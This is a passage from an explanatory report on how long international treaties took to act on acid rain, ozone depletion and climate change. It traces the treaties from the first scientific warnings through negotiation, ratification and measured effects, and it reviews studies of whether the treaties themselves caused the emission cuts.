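Ratification took longer as the treaties became more demanding. The 2012 amendment took effect only after Luxembourg became the eighteenth party to ratify it, according to AirClim, an environmental group. By then the main concern had shifted from lakes to human health, because large studies around 2000 had linked fine particles to early deaths.

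The parties are revising the Gothenburg Protocol again, aiming to halve the damage to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040. They disagree about ammonia, most of which comes from farming, and Britain argues that the technical rules for farms should be voluntary. In *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, AirClim expects no agreement before the end of 2027. Ruyssenaars (2026), in *Updates from the Convention*, gives December 2028 as a possible date, five years after the revision began. The new round of limits would then take about as long as the whole negotiation of the partial test ban, even though institutions, models and monitoring are already in place.

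### The United States and Canada

Canada had the same complaint about the United States that Sweden had about Britain. The two governments signed a memorandum of intent on cross-border air pollution in August 1980 but did not sign an agreement with limits until 13 March 1991. In the meantime, Canada joined the Helsinki Protocol, but the United States did not.

American domestic politics had held up an agreement with Canada. Once Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, the two governments signed one within months, and it took effect the same day. The main American commitment repeated the new law's requirement to cut yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by about ten million tons from the 1980 level. The law capped total emissions from large power stations and let their owners trade permits, so companies that could cut emissions cheaply could sell permits to those that could not. The treaty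 mostly recorded what Congress had already decided, though members of Congress had toured Europe to see the damage before making that decision.

### Emissions fell faster than lakes recovered

Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe have fallen by 80 per cent or more since their peak between 1980 and 1990, and US and Canadian emissions fell by about 80 per cent between 1980 and 2015. Emissions are still falling, and 25 of the 27 EU states had met their 2030 sulphur commitments by 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU air pollution targets largely met, but agriculture’s ammonia emissions persist*. Ammonia emissions in Europe had fallen by only 20 to 30 per cent by 2019.

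Lakes and soils respond more slowly because decades of acid rain wash out the calcium and magnesium that neutralise acid in the soil, and the weathering of rock replaces them very slowly. Until they are replaced, water draining through the soil can stay acidic even when the rain is much cleaner.

Long-term field studies revealed this delay. At Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire, scientists have measured what enters a valley in rain and what leaves it in the stream since the 1960s. The difference showed that acid rain had removed large amounts of calcium and magnesium from the soil. At Risdalsheia in Norway, researchers put a roof over a small catchment to keep out acid rain and watch the recovery. Grennfelt and colleagues expect the effects of past emissions to last for decades. This physical inertia is much shorter than that of carbon-14 from nuclear tests, but long enough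 that a lake may still be recovering forty years after governments adopted the first limits.

### Did the treaty cause the cuts?

A fall in emissions after a treaty does not prove that the treaty caused it. Governments that already plan to cut emissions have the least reason to refuse to join, and emissions can also fall for unrelated reasons. Several communist countries signed the Helsinki Protocol but made little progress during the 1980s, and their emissions fell substantially only when their industries collapsed around 1990.

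Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to separate the protocol's effect from these other causes. They compared emissions from 1980 to 1994 in 19 European countries, some of which ratified the protocol and some of which didn't, and adjusted for the fact that governments chose whether to ratify. Countries that ratified cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect. This suggests that governments committed to cuts they would have made anyway.

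The result depends on how researchers estimate what would have happened without the protocol. Aakvik and Tjøtta reached different results using emissions from 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002. Their 2007 draft assumed that each country's emissions had their own steady rate of growth or decline, and found that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by about 3 per cent a year. In the published version, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) let each country's trend follow a curve, and the effect was no longer significant. A curve can hide a treaty's effect by fitting the faster decline that the treaty caused. But if the decline was already speeding up, assuming a steady rate may wrongly attribute some of it to the treaty.

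Isaksen objected to such curves, and also to using only European countries for comparison. Countries that stayed out of the protocol still belonged to the convention, saw the same measurements and could buy the same cleaning technology. If this lowered their emissions too, the comparison would understate the effect. Isaksen therefore built a "synthetic" twin for each ratifying country, a weighted average of countries outside the protocol, including some beyond Europe. The weights were chosen so that the twin's emissions and economy matched the real country's as closely as possible before 1980, and any later gap was the estimated effect.

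By this method, emissions in the ratifying countries were 23 per cent lower than those of their twins after five years and 22 per cent lower after ten. Isaksen reached the same overall conclusion in the 2020 journal version. But the five and ten years run from 1980, the baseline year for the protocol's cuts. When Isaksen counted from 1987, when the protocol entered into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

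The whole gap therefore opened between 1980 and 1985, before the protocol could bind anyone. Isaksen argues that governments acted early because of the 1979 convention and because they expected limits. That may be right, but Isaksen concedes that countries may instead have been more inclined to join because their emissions were already falling. France, for example, was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power in those years for reasons that had little to do with acid rain. A twin matched on the years before 1980 cannot rule this out. Isaksen also had to leave out Germany, the country whose policy changed most, because reunification distorted its figures.

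Grennfelt and colleagues give the convention more credit than any single protocol. They say governments learned from the permanent monitoring network every year how much pollution they sent to each other, and critical loads gave them a reason to go beyond 30 per cent. Several of these scientists helped to build that system, so they are not neutral judges, and no one can observe what Europe would have done without the convention. Some evidence also counts against the later protocols. Isaksen cites a 2003 study by Finus and Tjøtta, which found that the Oslo ceilings were very close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest.

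The evidence doesn't show that the 30 per cent rule itself forced many governments to do more. There is a stronger case that the wider process influenced them, because the measurements changed what they believed about their own and their neighbours' emissions. Nobody has reliably quantified that influence.

### The six dates

The convention created the forum in which governments later negotiated limits, so the table uses its date for the mandate. Emissions began to fall before the protocol existed, so that early fall cannot count as an effect of the protocol. The last row instead uses the maps of critical loads, which show that the excess acid reaching ecosystems fell between 1990 and 2010.

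| Date | Acid rain | What filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | October 1967 | Earlier findings that other scientists ignored |
| Joint assessment | 1977 | Measuring how far sulphur travels |
| Mandate to negotiate | November 1979 | Bringing East and West into one convention |
| Adoption of binding limits | July 1985 | Resistance from large emitters; alarm over German forests |
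| Entry into force | 2 September 1987 | Ratification |
| First measured effect | Between 1990 and 2010 | New equipment, industrial collapse in the East, physical inertia |

It took 17 years and 8 months to get from the warning to a treaty that required countries to cut emissions. The 1979 convention came 12 years after the warning, but it did not require any cuts.

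## How long did it take to protect the ozone layer?

In 1987, governments adopted a treaty limiting the chemicals that destroy ozone, thirteen years after two chemists described the danger. Agreement took longer than it did for atmospheric nuclear tests but less time than for acid rain. Many people remember the response as taking only two years, counting from the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, but governments had been negotiating since 1982.

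Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Stratospheric Ozone*), where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

### The chlorine mechanism

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that are not very toxic, don't burn and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers began selling them in the 1930s, first as refrigerator coolants and later for use in spray cans and foams and for cleaning electronics. In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured one of them, CFC-11, in the air over the Atlantic and found roughly as much as industry had ever made. He wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

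Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gases would end up. They published their answer in the journal Nature on 28 June 1974:

1. CFCs neither dissolve in rain nor react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Above about 25 kilometres, they meet strong ultraviolet light that the ozone layer blocks lower down. It splits a chlorine atom off the molecule.
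3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat the process from the third step. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound that eventually sinks and rains out. Molina and Rowland also estimated that CFCs would remain in the air for 40 to 150 years, so the destruction would continue for generations after production stopped.

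Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The paper still counts as a credible warning because it described a detailed mechanism and other chemists quickly took it seriously. They had already spent several years debating whether exhaust from supersonic airliners could damage ozone in a similar way. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the main argument and estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the world's ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent.

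### Spray cans, and a pause

The first restrictions were national and covered spray cans, where CFCs were easiest to replace. In March 1978 US regulators banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers could switch to butane, pumps or roll-on sticks, which were often cheaper, and many American consumers had already stopped buying the old cans. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, did less. In 1980 it asked for a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans and froze CFC production capacity, but its factories had so much spare capacity that they could still increase production.

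Industry opposed further limits. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. Its managers argued that the case rested on computer models and that nobody had observed any damage, which was true. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, because they would have cost several times as much as CFCs and few customers would have paid the difference unless forced to.

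Changing estimates of ozone loss also made it reasonable to wait. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, the academy's estimate of the eventual loss rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A minister who read only the latest report could have concluded that the problem was going away. Meanwhile, growth in other uses of CFCs offset the benefit of the spray-can bans. World production of the two main CFCs fell until 1982, then rose to about its 1974 level by 1987.

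### A convention before the hole

International work began in March 1977, when UNEP brought experts to Washington to draw up a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. The plan organised research and monitoring and set up a committee to review the science, but it set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In May 1981 UNEP's Governing Council authorised negotiations on a framework convention, which began in Stockholm in January 1982.

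Two groups of countries soon disagreed about how to limit CFCs, and each proposed a rule that would cost the other money but require almost no change at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans worldwide, as most of them had already done at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had in place.

They couldn't settle this, so the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 obliged its parties only to cooperate, do research and exchange information. But the governments in Vienna passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue the talks and aim to adopt a protocol in 1987.

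Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the ozone hole. The survey had measured ozone above its Halley station since 1957. October levels, measured during the Antarctic spring, had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted such a large loss. A US satellite had recorded the same low values, but the processing software had marked them as possible errors.

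The explanation turned out to be chemical reactions on icy clouds. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica in winter, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the stable chlorine compounds that normally end the cycle of ozone destruction turn back into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, but other scientists attributed the loss to the solar cycle or shifting winds.

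### Why did governments agree in 1987?

Talks on the Montreal Protocol opened in Geneva in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987. The treaty froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then required industrial countries to halve it from mid-1998. It also froze the use of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose customers.

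The "two years" claim refers to the 28 months between the report of the hole and the protocol. Measured from the first warning, the protocol took thirteen years and almost three months. Governments had already scheduled the protocol talks before anyone outside a small circle of scientists knew about the hole, so they didn't start from nothing when they saw it, as the popular story suggests. The negotiations took only nine months, partly because the negotiators already had a convention, a forum and a joint assessment. UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other agencies had published that assessment in 1986, with contributions from about 150 scientists.

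People still disagree about what persuaded governments. The ozone hole is the obvious explanation, since it frightened the public in a way that a computer forecast could not. Yet Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that it played no part in the formal talks because nobody could prove what caused it. Research flights from Chile found the decisive evidence of chlorine's role in August and September 1987, but the scientists announced their results two weeks after the treaty's adoption. The delegates probably had the hole in mind, but the 50 per cent cut they agreed on looks much more like a compromise than a response to a proven catastrophe. The Americans had proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the Europeans had wanted a freeze.

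The availability of substitutes explains the spray-can bans of the 1970s better than it explains the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 nobody was selling a replacement for the CFCs used in refrigerators, or for many of those used as solvents. Companies knew of promising chemicals, and DuPont had said in 1986 that it could bring some to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. Governments were relying on products that companies had not finished developing, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish them.

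DuPont's change of position mattered, but it came in two steps that people often treat as one. In September 1986 the company and its trade association accepted international limits on CFCs. DuPont did not promise to stop making them until March 1988, days after an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. One explanation for the first step is that DuPont hoped to profit from patented substitutes. Another is that it feared American regulation. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act, and under the settlement the agency had to decide in 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further. A US-only rule would have hurt DuPont but not its European competitors, while a treaty would bind them all.

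That threat of regulation also helps explain American leadership. The EPA estimated that unchecked ozone loss would cause more than three million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. By that estimate, cutting CFCs would have paid for itself many times over even if the United States had acted alone. Some members of President Ronald Reagan's cabinet disagreed, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan nevertheless supported the negotiators in June 1987. Members of Congress put pressure on the Europeans by threatening trade restrictions against countries that refused to act.

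The United States had pushed for limits before 1985 and failed, so American leadership can't fully explain the 1987 agreement. Two things had changed by then: the prospect of a national rule had turned the largest producer from an opponent into a supporter, and European governments had accepted a joint assessment. The ozone hole seems to have had more influence on the next round of negotiations, when its cause was no longer in doubt.

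### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The limits set by the 1987 Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer. CFCs leave the air so slowly that halving emissions only makes their concentration rise more slowly. The EPA estimated at the time that emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent just to hold concentrations steady. The protocol also left out other important sources of chlorine, such as the solvent methyl chloroform.

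The negotiators had prepared for this in Article 2 of the protocol, which allows the parties to change the size and timing of cuts for any chemical already on its list. Such a change is called an *adjustment*. A party must circulate its proposal six months before a meeting. The parties then try to reach consensus, and if they fail they can decide by a two-thirds majority. The 1987 text also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Since 1992 it has instead had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrial countries. Six months after formal notice of the decision, the new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them. No parliament has to ratify them, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined.

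Adding a new chemical is different. It requires an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both methods in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992:

| Meeting | End of CFCs in industrial countries | Adjustment in force | Main chemicals added by amendment | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 2000 | March 1991 | Methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride | August 1992 |
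| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1996 | September 1993 | HCFCs, methyl bromide | June 1994 |

The adjustments became binding in eight to ten months, compared with 19 to 25 months for the amendments, and they applied to everyone at once. Within about five years of the Montreal meeting, countries had gone from promising to halve CFCs to promising to end them, and by an earlier date than the original deadline for halving them.

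Countries that had stayed out of the protocol joined after they were offered financial help. China and India planned to bring refrigerators to millions of households and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. Both joined after the parties created a fund in London to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Every state in the world has now ratified the protocol.

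### Chlorine fell first, and ozone followed

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, as the secretariat's head, Meg Seki, told the same meeting. Total chlorine from these chemicals in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1993 and was falling by the mid-1990s. The initial decline was mostly in methyl chloroform, which breaks down in about five years and which the 1987 text did not cover.

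Chlorine takes several more years to reach the stratosphere over Antarctica, where it peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

Changes in the ozone itself were harder to detect, because weather alters the size of the hole from year to year. In 2016 Solomon and her colleagues reported the first clear signs of healing. The September hole had shrunk by more than four million square kilometres since 2000, and they attributed about half of that to falling chlorine.

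In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) then applied a method that climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation. They used computer models to work out the pattern that falling chlorine should produce for each month and altitude, and looked for this "fingerprint" in satellite measurements since 2005. By 2018, 31 years after the treaty was adopted, the match was strong enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the recovery of the ozone itself was not just natural variation.

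The last two years show why researchers needed such a method. In 2025 the hole was among the weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, as WMO (2026) reports. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The chemistry had hardly changed, but an unusually strong polar vortex had kept the air cold. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles (roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

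In 2009 Newman and his colleagues modelled what would have happened without a treaty. With CFC production growing by 3 per cent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone was destroyed by 2065 in their model. The growth rate is an assumption, and some countries would surely have acted alone, so this is an upper estimate of what the treaty prevented.

### The secret CFC-11

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US atmospheric agency NOAA, and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. The amount of the gas in the air was still falling, but more slowly than it should have been. A year later, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, where investigators from a campaign group had found foam manufacturers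 still using CFC-11. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back sharply.

The episode can be read as either a failure or a success of the protocol. Somebody broke the rules on a large scale for years without any government reporting it, but independent scientists noticed, and the violation mostly ended within about two years of their announcement. The scientists were somewhat lucky with the location of the emissions, since few stations can trace emissions elsewhere. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

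Legal emissions are a problem too. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery (*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026).

### How much of the delay was policy?

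In their 2022 assessment, WMO and UNEP expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments keep their current policies. They have published the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, The Pulse of NH gave a slightly later date for the Antarctic hole to recover, "by the 2070s".

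If the 2066 estimate is right, the Antarctic ozone layer will have recovered 92 years after the warning. Governments took 13 years to adopt limits and another nine to end most CFC production in industrial countries. Developing countries followed by 2010. Recovery takes another 56 years mostly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. CFC-11 has an average atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years and CFC-12 about 102 years, so the share of a release left after *t* years is roughly e^(−t/52) for CFC-11 and e^(−t/102) for CFC-12. About 46 per cent of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1987 will still be in the air in 2066. Old refrigerators and insulating foam also keep leaking CFCs long after production ends.

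The ozone layer's slow recovery is partly due to the policy delay. Companies made roughly nine million tonnes of the two main CFCs between the warning and the treaty, and much of that gas is still in the air. An earlier treaty could not have made CFCs break down faster, but it would have left less of them in the air.

### The six dates

Governments began to negotiate while the estimates were still changing, so the mandate came before the joint assessment, whereas the assessment came first for nuclear tests and acid rain. The table uses the 1981 mandate for the convention because the protocol grew out of the same talks. It uses the fall of chlorine in the lower atmosphere, about seven years after the treaty's adoption, as the first measured effect.

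| Date | Ozone layer | What filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 28 June 1974 | Nobody had worked out where CFCs end up |
| Joint assessment | 1986 | Changing estimates of ozone loss |
| Mandate to negotiate | May 1981 | Research; national bans on spray cans |
| Adoption of binding limits | 16 September 1987 | Industry opposition; rival American and European proposals |
| Entry into force | 1 January 1989 | Ratification |
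| First measured effect | About 1994 | Phase-outs in industry; slow removal from the air |

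## How long has binding action on climate change taken?

In 1997, about eighteen years after a credible warning, governments adopted the first binding limits on the gases that warm the climate. Binding action on acid rain had taken about as long. But the climate limits covered only industrial countries, the United States never accepted them, and they expired in 2020. Global emissions are still close to their highest level ever, so nobody can yet say how long the interval from treaty to effect will be.

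Carbon dioxide warms the planet by slowing the escape of heat. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb part of this radiation and send some of it back down. When there is more of these gases, heat escapes to space from higher, colder air, which radiates less, so the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it receives. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming:

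ΔT ≈ S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

Here C₀ is the original concentration, C is the new one, ΔT is the eventual warming, and S is the *climate sensitivity*, the warming from doubling the concentration. Much of the scientific argument since 1896 has been about the size of S.

### Five possible starting points

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. He was trying to explain the ice ages, not to warn anyone. He expected a doubling to take thousands of years and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Most physicists rejected his result after laboratory tests suggested that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed all the heat it could. They overlooked the thin upper air, where extra carbon dioxide still traps more heat. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar claimed that global warming had already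 begun (Faragó, 2016, *The anthropogenic climate change hazard*), but few experts believed him.

Measurements that began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958 showed carbon dioxide rising every year. In November 1965 a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers wrote that the increase might noticeably change the climate by 2000, and that this could harm people. They said nobody could yet calculate the effects, but they hoped computers would soon make it possible. The only remedy they suggested was to spread reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not discuss burning less coal and oil.

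Over the next few years, scientists did much of the missing work. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a computer model to calculate a sensitivity of about 2.3°C, but did not present it as a danger. In 1970 Walter Bischof and Bert Bolin, who soon afterwards led Sweden's study of acid rain, predicted that the air would contain 371 to 378 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000. The measured average was 370, according to Faragó.

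In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether climate models could be trusted. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney compared the work of two American groups. One group's model showed about 2°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the other's showed about 4°C. Charney's panel looked for physical effects the modellers had missed that might cancel the warming, but found none. It widened the range by half a degree at each end, to 1.5–4.5°C, with 3°C as the most likely value. The panel also expected the oceans to delay the warming by decades, so governments that waited for visible proof might act too late.

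In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, at the invitation of UNEP, WMO and an international council of scientific unions. They concluded that methane and other gases would add substantially to the warming effect of carbon dioxide. By the 2030s, all these gases together could have the same effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide, decades earlier than carbon dioxide alone would. They also urged governments to consider a treaty. WMO and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. That report was the joint assessment, because governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports. The IPCC was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but thought it would take a decade or more to detect the resulting warming unequivocally.

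| Possible start | What it lacked, or added | Years to the first binding limits (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | No danger in his view; peers unconvinced | 101 |
| Johnson's advisers, 1965 | Named a danger but could not calculate it | 32 |
| Charney report, 1979 | Independent check of the mechanism and its size | 18 |
| Villach, 1985 | Other gases; a call to consider a treaty | 12 |
| IPCC, 1990 | Acceptance by governments | 7 |

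The Charney report best fits the definition of a credible warning. Johnson's advisers had evidence of rising carbon dioxide but no detailed account of its effects, and Manabe and Wetherald calculated the effects but gave no warning. Charney's panel provided both a calculation and a warning, and other experts soon treated its range as the standard estimate. The choice is debatable, because Johnson's advisers wrote earlier, in 1965, and turned out to be right. Starting in 1965 would add almost fourteen years.

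Governments signed treaties without waiting for a more precise estimate of how much warming a doubling of CO2 would cause. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) notes that the IPCC still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in its fifth assessment report, from 2013. The IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. But the uncertainty gave governments a reason to do little, because a delay does much less harm if a doubling causes 1.5°C of warming than if it causes 4.5°C.

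### A convention in fifteen months

The UN General Assembly mandated negotiations on a climate treaty in December 1990, four months after the IPCC finished its first report. Negotiators first met in February 1991 and adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, in time for the environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. As with the ozone treaty, they left binding limits for later.

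The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a binding treaty that entered into force in March 1994. Its parties must report their emissions and adopt climate programmes, and they share the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. European governments wanted the treaty to require industrial countries to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. President George H. W. Bush's administration refused, so the negotiators made this an "aim" that a country could miss without breaking the treaty.

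### Kyoto's double threshold

In Berlin in April 1995, the parties decided that the convention was not enough and agreed to negotiate limits for industrial countries only. These countries had caused most of the problem so far and could best afford to act. The talks ended in Kyoto on 11 December 1997 with the first binding limits on greenhouse gases.

The Kyoto Protocol gave 38 industrial countries and the European Community separate targets for their average emissions between 2008 and 2012. Together the targets amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The European Community had to cut by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent. A country could also meet its target by buying allowances from others or by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no limits.

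To enter into force, the protocol had to meet two conditions:

1. At least 55 parties to the convention had to ratify it.
2. The industrial countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Many small countries could meet the first condition by themselves, and they did so by May 2002. The second condition was meant to stop the protocol from binding a few countries while their main competitors remained unbound, but it also gave the largest emitters great power over whether the protocol took effect. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of the emissions counted and Russia for 17.4 per cent. Either could stay out without blocking the protocol, but if both did, the remaining countries would account for only 46.5 per cent, too little to meet the condition.

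In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol then could not enter into force without Russia, which ratified it in November 2004 after the European Union agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. It entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Its limits did not apply until 2008, almost thirty years after the Charney report.

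By then the limits covered a shrinking share of global emissions. China, which had no target, had become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, shortly before its first period ended. That December the remaining parties adopted new limits for 2013 to 2020, but Japan and Russia declined to take part. Those limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

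Grundmann compares climate change with ozone depletion to argue that scientific agreement does not naturally lead to policy. Scientists had studied carbon dioxide for much longer than CFCs, and measured it better, yet governments acted much faster on CFCs. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy, transport, housing and farming everywhere.

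### What does the Paris Agreement make binding?

The parties tried to write a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in 2009 and failed. Two years later, in Durban, they agreed to start new talks on an agreement that would apply to every country. They adopted the result, the Paris Agreement, on 12 December 2015. Under it, each government chooses its own target, called a *nationally determined contribution*. The parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

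Paris is a binding treaty, but most of its obligations concern procedure:

| A party must | A party need not |
|---|---|
| Submit a new pledge every five years | Promise any particular cut |
| Take measures at home that aim to meet the pledge | Achieve it |
| Report its emissions and progress, and accept expert review | Face a penalty for failure |
| Provide finance to developing countries, if it is a developed one | Pay any specified sum |

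The Paris Agreement deliberately left countries' emissions targets non-binding. In the last hours of the conference, American lawyers found that the text said developed countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. They had it changed to "should", because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. The OECD's *The Paris Agreement at ten years* describes the model as one of voluntary national commitments with periodic review. In 2015, for example, the United States promised to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. E&E News' *The Paris Agreement at 10* reported that the country would miss that target.

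The International Court of Justice took a stricter view of these duties in July 2025. In an advisory opinion, which is not binding, the judges said that a government's pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, and that the government must make a serious effort to fulfil it. The opinion may help people who sue their governments, but it does not set a numerical target for any country.

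The Paris Agreement's softer obligations made it quick to ratify. It also needed 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions to enter into force, but this time the percentage was of global emissions, so no two countries could block it. China and the United States joined on the same day in September 2016. President Barack Obama accepted the agreement without a Senate vote. It entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

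A president acting alone can withdraw the United States from an agreement that an earlier president joined the same way. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement from November 2020 to February 2021, and it left again in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. It therefore no longer has to submit pledges or report its progress under the agreement. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. That withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice.

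The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, didn't change anyone's obligations on emissions. Governments failed to adopt an overall political statement, which would not have set binding limits, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). They also failed to agree on guidance about what pledges should contain, and put it on the agenda of their next session. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) describes the dispute.

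The Paris Agreement does not set binding limits in the sense used here. No global treaty has capped any country's total greenhouse gas emissions since Kyoto's limits expired, although a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol limits one group of these gases, the hydrofluorocarbons used in refrigeration.

### Emissions since 1990

Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of UNEP's latest Emissions Gap Report. In 2025 they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 50 per cent above their 1990 level.

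That was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the estimate has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes, so nobody can tell whether emissions have peaked. Emissions from burning fossil fuels rose, but lower emissions from land use, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset the increase. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

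UNEP now projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries also fulfil their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also keep their long-term promises to reach net-zero emissions (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Forty-seven years after the Charney report, the world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C, and UNEP concludes that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree whatever governments do. Even in the most ambitious scenario UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C.

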